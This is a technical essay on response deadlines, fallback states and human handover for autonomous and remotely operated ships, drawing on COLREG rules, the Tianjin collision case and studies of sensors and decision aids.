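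Most fallbacks also last only for a limited time, and someone has to solve the original problem before that time runs out. A ship drifting at one and a half knots towards a coast three miles away has two hours. A ship holding position on batteries has until they run down. Bad weather can shorten both times. Two hours is plenty for a sleeping crew to wake and respond, but it may be too short for engineers or a tug to reach an uncrewed ship from port.

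DNV defines a last-resort level, separate from the ordinary fallback states, for a ship that cannot reach any of those states. A ship that has lost propulsion, for example, cannot leave a traffic lane or hold position, but it may still be able to drop an anchor, switch on the right lights and send a warning. A last resort should need as little working equipment as possible, since the ship will use it only after several things have failed.

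Reaching a fallback state takes time too. If t_F is the time the ship needs to get there, and H is the time from the alert until the danger arrives, then

H ≥ T_MR + m + t_F.

The operator has the first part of this time to respond, and the last part is kept for the automation to carry out the fallback if the operator does not come. In the example with the 12-mile radar, suppose the fallback is a full stop that takes seven minutes. The automation then has to begin the stop 23 minutes after detection, so T_DL at detection is 23 minutes instead of 26, and the alert has to sound three minutes sooner. The six-mile radar leaves only eight minutes before the stop has to begin, so an operator who needs ten could not leave the controls at all. Even a completed stop leaves the ship in the other vessel's path, so a safer fallback would first turn the ship out of the way, which takes even longer.

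### When the link to shore fails

If the link fails, the ship can't alert the operator and the operator can't control the ship. On a ship without a crew, T_MR is then unlimited until the connection returns. Because no value of T_DL can exceed it, the ship is outside its constrained autonomy domain, even in perfect weather.

A ship that loses its link still has the time T_DL provides. On an empty ocean, the ship with the 12-mile radar has 26 minutes, and each clear radar sweep restarts them, so it can sail on and wait for the link to recover. In a busy lane, it may have to start its fallback within a few minutes. This is the reasoning behind Porathe's different fallbacks for the ocean and the Channel. Under the MUNIN project's simpler rule, a ship that lost contact with its control centre should stop.

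Porathe also proposes a way to help the operator through short interruptions in the link. A copy of the ship's decision software would run ashore on the same data. When the link failed, the copy would continue from the last known situation and show what the ship was probably doing. The method suits gaps of seconds or perhaps minutes, because only the software on board would still receive the ship's sensor data, and the two copies would soon differ.

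Remote control without capable automation is much more vulnerable to a lost link. On the inland vessels that Schipper and Hijdra studied, a person ashore steers, and if the link fails completely, the vessel is likely to continue ahead, perhaps turning, with nobody in command. They concluded that a competent operator must stay in the wheelhouse throughout, unless the vessel can switch by itself to an autonomous mode that keeps it safely in position or on track until someone takes over. They assumed that the boatmaster would need at least three minutes to take over. At 15 kilometres an hour, a vessel travels 750 metres in that time, and on a winding river that stretch can include a bend and a bridge.

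Many inland vessels already have a track pilot, which steers them along a preset line. Schipper and Hijdra do not accept it as the autonomous mode, because it cannot detect and avoid other vessels, bridges or obstacles. In constrained-autonomy terms, it can steer for hours but does not guarantee a response deadline in traffic. For the same reason, they would give the shore operator a button that ends remote control at once only if the vessel has a suitable autonomous mode. The emergency button belongs in the wheelhouse, where the person who presses it can start steering.

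Spare connections make a total failure less likely. Schipper and Hijdra saw a system with three independent data channels, at least two of which had to be available. They suggest that any two should be able to carry all the data. If only one is left, it should still carry the position, rate of turn, radar picture and speed, along with the engine and steering controls, while the operators end the remote operation. This allows an orderly handover in many cases where the connection would otherwise be lost suddenly, provided that the channels do not all depend on the same mast, power supply or network.

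A ship with automatic collision avoidance can still collide with another after losing its link to a remote operator. Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023), in *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*, imagine an uncrewed cargo vessel under remote control. The operator sees that it will hit a crewed ship, but the link fails before the operator can change its course. The vessel switches to autonomous operation as designed, but heavy rain and salt on the cameras have degraded their images, and the automation cannot classify the other ship in time. That ship's crew expect the vessel to follow COLREG, and they realise that it will not turn only when it is too late to avoid it. The ships collide and several of the crew die.

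The case is invented, so it is not evidence of how often this would happen, but it shows a weakness in treating autonomy as the fallback for remote control. The automation takes over when danger is already close, in conditions it may not be able to handle. Designers could reduce this risk by having the automation continuously check, while a human steers, whether it could take over if the link failed at that moment. With salt on the cameras it could not, and the vessel should slow down or keep further away from other ships before anything goes wrong.

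Porter and colleagues use the case to show how many parties could share responsibility for the deaths, including the communications provider, the remote operator, the vessel's owner and the manufacturers of the vessel, the sensors and the collision-avoidance system. A lawyer might concentrate on the dirty cameras, because proving poor maintenance is easier than tracing a software failure to a person. One of Porter and colleagues' tests for assigning a task fairly is whether the person can do it, and they consider it unrealistic to expect someone to take over an autonomous vehicle instantly. By that test, an owner who allows the operator less time than T_MR cannot fairly blame the operator for being late.

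### A cautious manoeuvre while the operator prepares

While the automation waits for the operator, it has to keep the ship safe, which is difficult if it raised the alert because of something it cannot interpret. Christensen and colleagues tested Semantic Lookout, a method for this interval. They designed it around the 2024 draft of the MASS Code, which required that an operator be able to override the navigation system at any time and that the system not change the voyage plan without approval. The method therefore chooses only one short manoeuvre, which the operator can interrupt immediately.

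When an alert arrives, the software takes a single camera image and marks the water in it. It then draws and numbers at most 15 short, straight paths on the image, all of them on water and clear of obstacles. A vision-language model, which interprets pictures and answers in text, selects either a path or the option to hold position, and gives the operator a brief description of the hazard and the reason for its choice. The vessel follows any path selected at one knot until the operator takes control or the alert ends. If the model returns no answer or an unusable one, or if there is no safe path, the vessel holds position.

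The 40 test scenes came from a sheltered harbour. Ten showed a flag warning of divers, ten a person in the water, ten a fire and ten a sign such as "keep out". The researchers added the fires and signs with image-editing software. They first tested how well various models understood the scenes, and another language model graded the answers from zero to one. The best score was 0.87, from a model that took 30 seconds, while a faster one scored 0.83 in under six seconds.

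Choosing a good path was harder than describing the scene. For each scene, at least 11 people marked the paths they found acceptable and picked the best one. The researchers compared the best-performing model with two simple rules. The model took about 16 seconds and chose by majority over three attempts.

| Method | Choice acceptable to at least 60% of raters | Choice among the raters' favourites |
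|---|---|---|
| Vision-language model | 27 of 40 scenes | 19 of 40 |
| Always hold position | 18 of 40 | 15 of 40 |
| Always take the path furthest to starboard | 20 of 40 | 5 of 40 |

The model did better than either rule, but with only 40 scenes, its lead exceeds the margins of error in just one of the four comparisons, which is against the starboard rule on choosing the raters' favourites. In 13 scenes it chose an option that most or nearly most raters would not have accepted. Small hazards caused the most trouble. Models often missed the divers' flag or mistook a distant person in the water for a buoy, and in these cases the wrong path could kill someone.

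In the ten fire scenes, the researchers simulated the chosen manoeuvre for a minute. The vessel ended up an average of 3.5 metres further from the fire. Keeping its course would have brought it an average of 4.3 metres closer, and holding position would have left the distance unchanged. One scene, in which the vessel moved 19.5 metres further away, accounts for more than half of the total improvement over holding position, so the average is a poor guide to a typical case.

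Finally, Christensen and colleagues ran the whole sequence five times on the water with a divers' flag. It worked each time, and a remote operator took over with the joystick and brought the vessel to a dock. But the researchers raised the alerts by hand, so these runs did not test whether the vessel would notice the flag. The model took about 30 seconds to answer. That delay matters little for a small vessel starting from rest, as this one did, but a cargo ship at 12 knots covers 185 metres in that time and would have to start slowing down before the answer arrived.

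The method also uses only a forward-facing camera, and the researchers did not test it at night, in glare or in heavy rain. It makes one decision and does not revise it if the hazard moves. Newer models may be faster and better at spotting a small flag, but they would still have only the forward view. For now, holding position is a strong alternative wherever a vessel can do it safely, and the model's main advantage is in scenes where staying put is the wrong choice.

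## Why collision avoidance is the hardest case

The time before a battery runs flat or a drifting ship reaches the coast depends on physics, so the automation can calculate it. In an encounter with another ship, the time left also depends on what the people on that ship decide. The automation can try to predict their decision from the ship's movements and the rules that apply, but the prediction may be wrong.

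The worst-case assumption that gave a usable deadline in the earlier head-on example leaves almost no time when other ships are close. Suppose two ships on opposite courses, each doing 12 knots, will pass a mile apart. If the other ship makes a right-angled turn towards one's own track when it is one mile ahead and one mile off to the side, the ships will collide in five minutes. With four minutes reserved for avoiding action, T_DL is one minute. Automation designed to allow for such a turn from every ship would require the operator to stay at the controls whenever another vessel passed at that distance. To let the operator leave, it must be designed on the assumption that other ships will mostly follow COLREG, so its deadline is reliable only if they do.

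Rødseth and colleagues thought that regulations better suited to automation, or new ways for ships to exchange information, might overcome the problem. Until then, they expected ships to need a human operator in many cases to limit risk and liability.

### What the rules require

COLREG groups its steering rules by visibility. According to the contents list in Starpath's *International Regulations for Preventing Collisions at Sea, 1972* (2003), Rules 4 to 10 apply in any visibility, Rules 11 to 18 apply to vessels in sight of one another, and Rule 19 applies in restricted visibility. These are the ones that matter most here:

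| Rule | When it applies | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | A ship acts to avoid a collision | Action in ample time and large enough for the other ship to notice, not a series of small changes |
| 13 | One ship comes up on another from more than 22.5° behind its beam (the direction straight out to the side) | The overtaking ship keeps clear |
| 14 | Two power-driven ships meet on opposite or nearly opposite courses | Both turn to starboard |
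| 15 | Two power-driven ships cross | The one with the other on its starboard side gives way and, if possible, does not cross ahead |
| 16 | A ship has to give way | Early and substantial action to keep well clear |
| 17 | The other ship has to give way | Hold course and speed at first; act later if the other ship does not |
| 19 | Ships in or near restricted visibility cannot see each other | Each ship acts in ample time if the two are getting too close |

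Under Rule 19, neither ship has to hold its course. This makes the deadline simpler in one respect, because a ship does not have to wait and see what the other will do. A ship that detects another by radar alone should avoid turning to port for a vessel ahead of its beam, unless it is overtaking that vessel. It should also avoid turning towards a vessel alongside or behind it.

The difficulty is that the applicable rule can change when ships sight each other. Suppose a ship hidden by a fog bank approaches from the port side and comes into view three miles away. Its radar echo looks the same as before, but one's own ship, which had to take early avoiding action while the other was hidden, may now have to hold its course. Automation that relies on radar therefore needs a camera or visibility sensor to determine which rule applies, and even then it cannot be sure that the other crew has seen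 its ship.

### How much time is ample?

COLREG does not define "ample" in minutes or "substantial" in degrees, so a judge has to decide when an accident reaches court. *With Eyes Open into the Jaws of Death* (Bozzi, 2024) describes a collision off Tianjin, China, on 29 August 2020 between *FMG Sydney*, leaving the port, and *MSC Apollo*, entering it. *Apollo* had *Sydney* on its starboard side and had to give way.

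In the English Admiralty Court, nautical assessors (experienced mariners who advise the judge) put the smallest safe CPA for these two ships at half a mile if *Apollo* passed behind *Sydney* and one mile if it passed ahead. The predicted CPA fell below half a mile 12 minutes before the collision, so the court held that *Apollo*'s duty to keep clear began then. *Apollo*'s side argued that it began only about five and a half minutes before the collision. Even with hindsight, the court and *Apollo*'s side differed by more than six minutes on when the rules had started to apply, which is over half of the 11-minute deadline in the head-on example.

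An algorithm needs its numbers in advance. Eriksen, Bitar and colleagues (2019), in *Hybrid Collision Avoidance for ASVs Compliant with COLREGs Rules 8 and 13–17*, wrote one for *Telemetron*, a fast Norwegian boat that can sail with or without a crew. Their program treats another vessel as a collision risk when

CPA < d_max and t_min ≤ TCPA ≤ t_max.

The lower time limit is usually zero, which excludes vessels that are already moving away. If both conditions hold, the program uses the vessels' positions and courses to decide whether the ship is overtaking, meeting head-on, giving way or standing on. It uses separate limits to decide when the risk has passed, because a CPA hovering around d_max could otherwise switch the rule on and off every few seconds. To satisfy Rule 8, the program also weighs changes of course and speed to favour one clear manoeuvre over several small ones.

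Eriksen and colleagues left d_max and t_max for the user to tune, and the choice can change how an ordinary encounter is handled. If a ship is going to pass 0.8 miles behind another, B ZERO's limit of 1.5 miles would bring an officer to the bridge, but the Tianjin assessors would have considered the distance safe. Both figures may be reasonable, since B ZERO is meant for open water and the collision happened in the approach to a busy port. But a ship that sails between open water and a busy port needs different thresholds along the way, and its response deadline changes with them.

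Rule 14 also does not define "nearly opposite" courses. Court decisions suggest a difference of up to six degrees, but Eriksen and colleagues used a wider region based on 22.5 degrees, which earlier researchers had recommended as more robust. If another ship is ten degrees off the opposite course, the program classifies the encounter as head-on, in which case both ships should turn to starboard. The other ship's officer may see a crossing, in which one ship should hold its course. A starboard turn is usually safe in either case, but relying on the other ship to do the same would be dangerous.

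### The ship that has to wait

The duty to hold course gives the other ship something predictable to avoid. It also means that the stand-on ship has to sail towards a possible collision while it waits for somebody else to act. Rule 17 divides this wait into three stages:

1. The stand-on ship must keep its course and speed.
2. It may act alone as soon as it becomes apparent that the other ship is not taking appropriate action.
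3. It must act once the ships are so close that the other ship cannot prevent a collision by itself.

In the second stage, a power-driven ship in a crossing should, if possible, not turn to port for a vessel on its port side. If it did, and the give-way ship finally reacted with the normal turn to starboard, the two would turn towards each other.

The second stage was new. Under the older rules, a stand-on ship that acted before the last moment could itself be at fault. The US Coast Guard (1973) explained that the new regulations would allow such a ship to act "somewhat earlier". According to Bozzi, courts have since blamed ships for not using this permission, so it has become almost a duty.

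The Tianjin collision shows how quickly the stages can pass:

| Minutes before the collision | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12 | A risk of collision arises. *Apollo* has to keep clear |
| 10 to 6 | *Apollo* turns 25° to port in four small steps |
| 6½ | *Sydney* starts tracking *Apollo* on radar |
| 6 | *Apollo* is now on course to cross 0.2 miles ahead of *Sydney* |
| 5½ | *Sydney*'s master still assumes that *Apollo* will pass behind |
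| 3½ | *Sydney* turns to starboard |
| 2 | *Apollo* can no longer prevent the collision alone. *Sydney* must act |
| 1½ | *Sydney* orders the rudder hard to starboard |

Suppose automation had been steering *Sydney* and an operator had to be ready by the start of the third stage. An operator who needed one minute to take over would have required an alert three minutes before the collision. One who needed ten minutes would have required it 12 minutes before, when the risk first arose and *Apollo* had not yet done anything wrong.

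Even that would have been too late to guarantee safety. *Sydney* turned hard to starboard within half a minute of the third stage beginning, and the ships still collided. If two ships handle about equally well, then once one can no longer avoid a collision by its own action, the other probably can't either. A loaded tanker standing on for a more agile ferry may lose its last chance even earlier, while the rule permits it to act but does not yet require it to. The response deadline must therefore fall in the second stage, and the start of that stage cannot be predicted because it depends on when the other ship's failure to keep clear becomes apparent.

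*Apollo* came onto a course to cross ahead of *Sydney* six minutes before the collision. If *Sydney*'s operator had to be ready by then, an operator who needed one minute to get ready would have needed an alert seven minutes before the collision. One who needed ten minutes would have needed it 16 minutes before, when there was not yet any risk of collision. A system that woke an officer this early would have to do so for almost every ship that might cross its path. Suppose 95 of every 100 give-way ships turn in good time. Calling at the first sign of risk then produces 95 unnecessary calls for every five useful ones, while waiting for a clear failure leaves enough time only for someone already close to the controls. B ZERO's limits partly reflect this difficulty, since the system calls the officer three minutes earlier when the other ship must give way than when its own ship can avoid the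 collision risk by turning.

Bozzi writes that a stand-on ship in any doubt about the other ship's intentions must keep the closest watch and be ready to act. Under constrained autonomy, the operator may still be walking to the bridge at that point.

An operator who took over *Sydney* three minutes before the collision would also have found a confusing situation. *Apollo*'s bridge team had already misread one of *Sydney*'s turns as a sign that *Sydney* would pass behind *Apollo*. The team was also negotiating by radio with two other ships and misunderstood one of them. It then proposed that *Sydney* pass starboard to starboard, which *Sydney*'s master refused. *Apollo*'s side later argued that *Sydney* could have prevented the collision by turning to port, but the court said that Rule 17 did not permit that turn, even if hindsight showed that it would have worked. The operator would have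 had to choose a direction at once, without time to see whether it was working.

### Can the automation handle it alone?

If people cannot arrive in time, the automation has to handle the later stages itself. Eriksen and colleagues divided Rule 17 between two layers of software. The middle layer looks further ahead and makes the boat hold its course when it is the stand-on vessel. The lowest layer looks only a short way ahead, keeps smaller safety margins and is not required to stand on, so it turns the boat away if another vessel gets too close. Because closeness alone triggers the turn, the software does not have to judge when the other crew's failure to give way has become "apparent".

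The system avoided collisions in all three simulated scenarios, including encounters with several vessels and with vessels that ignored COLREG. But *Telemetron* can do 35 knots and has a steerable outboard engine, so it can react late and still avoid a collision. A cargo ship would need much larger margins in the lowest layer, and might then often turn away from ships that were about to give way.

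In these simulations, the other vessels follow a script. The MAXCMAS project, whose partners included Rolls-Royce and Lloyd's Register, also used networked bridge simulators of the sort used to train officers at maritime academies. Mediavilla Varas, Bhuiyan and colleagues (2017) reported suitable avoiding action in both desktop and bridge-simulator tests. The Engineer's *New algorithms help autonomous vessels avoid collisions at sea* reports that the £1.3 million project's system avoided collisions even when approaching crewed ships interpreted the rules differently, which makes the result more relevant to Tianjin than a test in which everyone agrees on the rules. However, the finding comes from the organisations that developed the system, and a report of "suitable" action doesn't give a designer a failure rate from which to calculate a deadline.

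### Taking over in the middle of a turn

Rødseth and colleagues' four-state controller does not distinguish between taking control on a steady course and taking control halfway through a manoeuvre.

Suppose the automation has started a 60-degree turn to starboard to pass behind a crossing ship, and the operator takes over after 20 degrees. The screen may still show a very small CPA, because CPA is usually calculated as if the ship will hold its present heading. An operator who does not know about the remaining 40 degrees could conclude that the turn is failing and reverse it. Stopping at 20 degrees would also be risky, since the other ship's crew might not notice so small a change. At Tianjin, a single five-degree turn changed *Apollo*'s predicted passage from 0.4 miles behind *Sydney* to 0.2 miles ahead. During a manoeuvre, the automation therefore has to calculate T_DL from the planned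 path and show that path to the operator.

The gradual handover that Christensen and colleagues used has a weakness in collision avoidance, because blending the automation's and the operator's commands can steer the vessel in a way neither intended. If the automation steers 20 degrees to starboard and the operator 20 degrees to port, the commands cancel out when the blending factor α reaches one third, and the vessel goes straight ahead. If both steer to starboard, the vessel initially turns harder than either wants. This hardly matters on a slow boat with plenty of room, but a few seconds without rudder could matter to a ship that has started its turn at the last safe moment.

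Designers could recommend that the operator take over either before the turn or after the ship has steadied on its new course. If the turn takes three minutes, waiting for it to finish can add as much as three minutes to T_MR, so the alert has to come earlier. The automation could not enforce this wait if the operator had the right to override it at any time, as in the 2024 draft of the MASS Code.

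### Avoiding one ship and meeting another

Rules 13 to 17 describe encounters between two ships. *Apollo* had *Sydney* and three other ships on its starboard side, so the five ships formed ten pairs. Each pair may have its own give-way and stand-on vessel, and a manoeuvre that is right for one pair can be wrong for another.

Suppose a ship has to give way to vessel A, which is crossing from starboard. Vessel B is crossing from port and plans to pass close behind the ship, while vessel C is slowly overtaking on the starboard side. If the ship turns to starboard for A, it turns towards C. If it slows down for A, it closes the gap that B was going to use and breaks its duty to hold its speed for B.

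The response deadline in such a case can be much shorter than the deadline for any one of the ships. Suppose A would hit the ship in 15 minutes and avoiding action takes four. A alone would then allow a T_DL of 11 minutes. C is on a parallel course and poses no danger by itself, but in five minutes it will be alongside and will block a turn to starboard until after A arrives. The ship must therefore start that turn within five minutes. Automation that checked each ship separately and took the shortest deadline would still give the operator 11 minutes, which is six too many.

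One common method, *velocity obstacles*, considers all nearby vessels together. For each vessel, the program finds every combination of course and speed that would lead to a collision if that vessel held its own course and speed. It removes these combinations and picks the best of the rest, but there may be none left. Suppose COLREG allows a ship only turns of up to 90 degrees to starboard, and each nearby vessel rules out a 50-degree sector. One vessel leaves at least 40 degrees free, but two can block the whole range. The ship is then in the undetermined region described earlier, and the program may detect this only when its search finds no remaining option.

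Waltz and Okhrin (2022), in *Spatial-temporal recurrent reinforcement learning for autonomous ships*, trained a neural network by trial and error in simulation to steer a 320-metre tanker. Their network accepts any number of other ships, whereas some earlier researchers had simplified the problem by considering only the most dangerous ship or by training a separate network for each possible number. It also takes earlier observations into account, because AIS reports can arrive late or contain errors.

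They tested it on the 18 Imazu problems, a standard set of encounters with several ships, as well as on single-ship encounters and situations in which several ships used the same network. They reported that the tanker reached its destination without a collision in every case and obeyed the traffic rules. The 18 problems are a fixed set of test cases, and the simulation had no wind, waves or current. Even if the problems were a random sample of real traffic, a perfect score would be compatible with a failure rate of about 15 per cent. The result shows that a network can learn to handle crowded situations. It does not show how often the network would fail at sea, or whether it could detect that it was about to make a mistake, as constrained autonomy requires.

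### Ships that the detector misses

All of these methods start from a list of nearby vessels. If a camera supplies part of that list, the software that recognises vessels has usually been trained on example images. As a result, its developers can measure how often it succeeds but cannot list what it will miss.

This makes it difficult to choose R, the detection range in the formula for T_DL. Suppose tests show that the detector finds 80 per cent of ships at six miles, 95 per cent at four and 99 per cent at three. For the head-on encounter at a combined 24 knots, the designer has these options:

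| Detection range used | Share of ships detected by then | T_DL |
|---|---|---|
| 6 miles | 80% | 11 minutes |
| 4 miles | 95% | 6 minutes |
| 3 miles | 99% | 3½ minutes |

Taking more pictures of a ship reduces missed detections less than the error rate for a single picture suggests, because the errors are unlikely to be independent. A white hull in bright glare is likely to be as hard to recognise in the fifth picture as in the first. If the errors were independent, a detector that misses one ship in ten on a single picture would miss the same ship in all five pictures only once in 100,000 cases.

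Rødseth's idea of limiting the conditions would remove the need to describe the detector. A designer might, for example, put the automation in charge only when visibility is at least five miles, no more than three ships are within six miles, and none is closer than two miles. The operator would then handle crowded scenes, in which ships hide one another.

Such limits make failures rarer but do not rule them out. The divers' flags that Christensen and colleagues' models missed, for example, were in a sheltered harbour. The limit of three nearby ships is also hard to enforce, because the automation has to count the ships and will leave out any that its detector misses. It could then wrongly classify itself as inside its constrained autonomy domain. A separate source, such as radar or a shore station, should do the counting. It will miss some vessels too, but probably not always the same ones.

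### What operators can see and correct

If the automation does not detect its own mistake, it will not alert anyone. An autonomous vessel leaves its planned track when it detects a hazard, so a false detection or a system fault can send it into danger. The University of York's *Boundaries Of AUTonomy (BOAUT)* project studied whether operators ashore, with their wider view of the traffic, could notice these mistaken deviations. The researchers first defined an operational design domain for monitoring vessels near the coast and validated it in simulations and in real conditions.

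The University of York reports that operators can detect and diagnose such deviations in time to act. Its summary gives no response times or success rates, so we can't derive a value for T_MR from it. The method also requires somebody to be watching, which constrained autonomy is supposed to make unnecessary. In a stand-on encounter, the operator may not be able to tell a justified turn from a mistaken one at first.

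In trials with maritime practitioners, the project also identified problems that need more attention. One is that people may unfairly blame operators who had no meaningful influence over an accident. An operator called to *Sydney*'s controls two minutes before the collision would have been in that position. Another is how to let a person help the automation without taking full control. For example, an operator could tell the ship that a small echo is a fishing boat at anchor, and leave the automation to finish its turn. This would be quicker than a complete handover and avoid the problems of taking over mid-manoeuvre, but the operator would still have to be available and right about the boat. The researchers also wanted dependable ways to use information from untrusted sources, such as members of the public.

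Asplund and Ulfvengren, who worked on the project, asked operators from two Swedish transport agencies to think aloud as they worked through simulated emergencies. They recommend that future studies use more flexible scenarios and worry less about realism. This seems sensible for collision avoidance, where a fixed script removes much of the uncertainty about what the other ship will do.

Operators could judge a manoeuvre more quickly if they knew which ship it was meant to avoid, which rule the automation was applying, and what the final heading would be. *Understanding Operator Attitudes Toward AI-Supported Decision Making in Maritime Operations* tested a simpler kind of explanation. The 66 respondents imagined being a master who had arrived on the bridge late, after the officer had delayed calling them about a close encounter. They first saw only chart and AIS images, then saw them with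 an assistant's decision and a display of how much speed and rudder had contributed to it. One scenario was straightforward, while the other included four more vessels, a fishing boat and a buoy.

Respondents trusted the assistant about equally in both scenarios (p = 0.94), and mostly said its advice had not changed what they intended to do. Since the advice was always correct, the survey could not show whether they would have noticed a bad recommendation. It also used still images, so it did not measure whether explanations save time. Some respondents doubted that the assistant could handle complex traffic in which one encounter leads to the next.

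Ships could also address the original uncertainty more directly by sharing their intentions. If *Apollo* had transmitted its planned track, *Sydney* might have known several minutes earlier that it would cross ahead. The two ships did exchange intentions by radio, but this did not help because each wanted a different passing. The court also held that *Sydney* was right not to agree to *Apollo*'s proposal, since an agreement between ships does not override COLREG. Automation could use another ship's announced track to extend its response deadline only if that track complied with the rules and the other ship could be relied on to follow it.

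## What happens when conditions worsen

A response deadline is valid only in the conditions for which the automation calculated it. In the earlier head-on example, the ship could detect others at six miles, and T_DL was 11 minutes. If fog cuts that range to two miles, the ships will meet five minutes after detection instead of 15. Avoiding action still takes up the last four minutes, so T_DL falls to one minute.

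Reducing the detection range by two thirds has shortened the operator's deadline by more than nine tenths, because the ship still needs four minutes to turn. At this closing speed, each mile of lost range shortens the deadline by two and a half minutes, and at a range of 1.6 miles the operator has no time to respond.

### Cameras, lidar and radar in bad weather

In fog, a camera loses sight of a ship at roughly the same distance as a human lookout does. Cameras can also fail in clear air, and *Navigating the Uncharted Waters* (2025) lists glare, reflections and spray among the causes.

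Fog affects lidar more because the laser pulse has to cross it twice. Meteorologists usually define visibility as the distance over which a beam of light loses 95 per cent of its strength. If visibility is 200 metres, a pulse covers that distance travelling to an object 100 metres away and back, so the sensor receives only about a twentieth of the light it would in clear air. Rain, snow and haze weaken the pulse in the same way. *Navigational Safety of Marine Surface Vehicles in Restricted Visibility* (2026) also lists strong light and reflections from the water as sources of interference.

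Marine radar works almost as well in fog as in clear air. Heavy rain and steep waves cause more trouble because their echoes can hide a small boat. Even in good weather, radar can miss wooden boats and floating debris. Automation that has to avoid such boats also needs a camera, and in fog it can detect them only within the camera's range. In the head-on example, fog could therefore cut the detection range for a wooden fishing boat to two miles even with the radar working normally, while a steel cargo ship would still show up at six miles.

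Ships could also carry the compact radar that carmakers use. *Near-Range Environmental Perception for Inland Waterway Vessels* (2024) compares it with lidar on inland vessels, where bridges and locks leave little room. The radar works in bad weather but reaches only about 200 metres. That may help a vessel enter a lock, but two ships closing at 24 knots cover that distance in 16 seconds, which is too little time for anyone to reach the ship's bridge.

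Published comparisons describe these effects mostly in words, but a designer needs distances in miles. The best source would probably be the ship itself. If it recorded the weather and the distance at which its sensors first detected vessels of known size, the owner would have a detection range for each kind of weather after a few months.

### How much time each change costs

Fog and rain reduce R, the detection range. Other changes increase t_A, the time the ship needs for avoiding action. High waves rule out hard turns, so the ship has to start turning earlier. A steering fault slows the rudder, and in dense traffic another vessel may block the normal turn. The table applies invented values to the head-on example.

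| Conditions | Detection range | Time for avoiding action | T_DL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear and calm | 6 miles | 4 min | 11 min |
| Heavy rain | 4 miles | 4 min | 6 min |
| Fog | 2 miles | 4 min | 1 min |
| High waves | 6 miles | 6 min | 9 min |
| Denser traffic | 6 miles | 8 min | 7 min |
| Steering fault | 6 miles | 9 min | 6 min |
| Heavy rain, high waves and denser traffic together | 4 miles | 10 min | 0 min |

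The last row assumes that the extra minutes for waves and traffic add up. Rain, waves or traffic alone would leave at least six minutes, but all three together would leave none. A list of separate limits such as B ZERO's could fail to account for this combined effect.

A weaker link to shore shortens T_DL only if the automation uses data from shore. In the earlier example, losing the shore radar would cut the guaranteed time from 21 minutes to 11. Otherwise, a weaker link mostly affects the operator. If the video is blurred or freezes every few seconds, the operator needs longer to understand the situation, so T_MR rises.

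### When the deadline drops at once

As another ship approaches, the time left to respond (T_DL) falls steadily. If the operator needs two minutes and the automation adds a two-minute margin, it raises the alert when four minutes are left, and the operator is ready with two minutes to spare. But a change in conditions can make T_DL drop suddenly, for example from 11 minutes in one calculation to one minute in the next. The alert then comes too late for an operator who needs two minutes.

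The drop in guaranteed time is sometimes less sudden than it looks. If fog forms over the whole area at once, and the last clear picture showed no vessel within six miles, the operator still has 11 minutes from the time of that picture. The guaranteed time runs down normally, and an immediate alert leaves the operator plenty of time.

However, fog often lies in banks, and what is inside may not be clear from the ship. Suppose visibility inside a bank is two miles. From 0.4 miles outside it, the camera can see 2.4 miles ahead, which gives a T_DL of two minutes. If the automation measures visibility only in the air around the ship, it will still be using a visibility of six miles and a T_DL of 11 minutes. It will not correct these figures until the ship enters the fog, when an unseen boat could be just over two miles ahead and only one minute is left. By then the true deadline will have been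 shrinking for 20 minutes, since the ship was four miles from the bank.

When equipment fails, even perfect knowledge of the situation beforehand may not help. Suppose another ship is four miles away, the two will meet in ten minutes, and T_DL is six minutes. One of the steering pumps then fails, and the ship needs nine minutes instead of four to take avoiding action. T_DL immediately falls to one minute. The automation may detect the fault within a second and still call the operator too late.

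### Calling the operator earlier

Rødseth's condition in Lee and Rødseth's Busan volume would prevent such surprises. It requires every operator-only state that could follow the present one to stay safe for longer than T_OCL, the response time that the design allows the operator. If T_OCL is two minutes and the ship would stay safe for only one minute in fog, the automation must not sail alone anywhere fog could form, even in sunshine.

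Keeping the operator at the controls whenever conditions could worsen is safe but takes up a lot of their time. If a ship spends 300 nights a year at sea, and fog could form on 100 of them but forms on only six, the operator would have to stay at the controls for all 100 nights, 94 of them unnecessarily.

Equipment can fail at any time, so the condition is even stricter for faults. If losing the radar would give the operator less than two minutes to respond, they could never leave the controls. Designers would therefore use the condition mainly to find where the ship needs a second radar, another steering pump or a camera that works in the dark. They would also have to decide which failures are too unlikely to count, since almost any is possible.

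Rødseth and colleagues later defined T_DL for one specific operational scenario, which makes it easier to calculate but can leave out a change of weather. Designers can include that change by using the path method described earlier. If fog could arrive at any moment, its arrival adds zero minutes to the path, and the foggy state that follows adds one. Even before any fog appears, T_DL is therefore one minute, and the two methods give the same result.

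Watching trends is a less demanding remedy. If visibility falls from six miles to five in ten minutes and keeps falling at that rate, it will reach 2.4 miles after another 26 minutes, and T_DL will then equal the two minutes the operator needs. The automation could ask the operator to look at the situation now and take over in 20 minutes. This works for gradual changes, such as an overheating bearing or a draining battery, but not for a broken cable or a fog bank that the ship's sensors cannot detect from outside.

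Weather forecasts can predict the fog bank, and Ugé and Hochgeschurz rely on them for voyage planning in B ZERO. A plan made days earlier may put the fog in the wrong place, so the ship also needs updates during the voyage. A report of fog four nautical miles ahead, from a coastal visibility sensor or another vessel, would give a ship travelling at 12 knots 20 minutes' notice.

Forecasts would reduce the number of nights the operator is on duty. If a year had six foggy nights and forecasts predicted fog on 15 nights, including five of those six, the operator would stay at the controls for 15 nights instead of 100. On the other foggy night, the operator would have no warning and the ship would depend on its fallback.

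### Slowing down to gain time

The automation can also gain time by slowing the ship. COLREG already requires ships to keep to a speed that is safe for the visibility, the traffic and their own manoeuvrability. With a detection range of two miles and four minutes for avoiding action, T_DL changes with speed as follows.

| Own speed | Other ship at 12 knots | Other ship at 24 knots |
|---|---|---|
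| 12 knots | 1 min | None |
| 8 knots | 2 min | None |
| 4 knots | 3.5 min | 0.3 min |

Slowing down can remove only a ship's own share of the closing speed. If the ship is moving at 4 knots, an operator who needs two minutes can respond in time to another ship moving at 12 knots, but not to a fast container ship.

The rudder is also less effective at low speed. If avoiding action at 4 knots took six minutes instead of four, T_DL would be 1.5 minutes, and the operator would be late again. Designers therefore have to recalculate t_A for each speed. On some ships, a moderate speed will give the operator more time than a very low one.

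A heavy ship also takes time to slow down. If it loses one knot a minute, it needs four minutes to slow from 12 knots to 8, where T_DL reaches two minutes. A ship that starts slowing when it enters the fog is exposed for most of that time. To reach 8 knots by the edge of the fog, it would have to start about 0.7 miles earlier, which again requires the automation to have information about the fog in advance.

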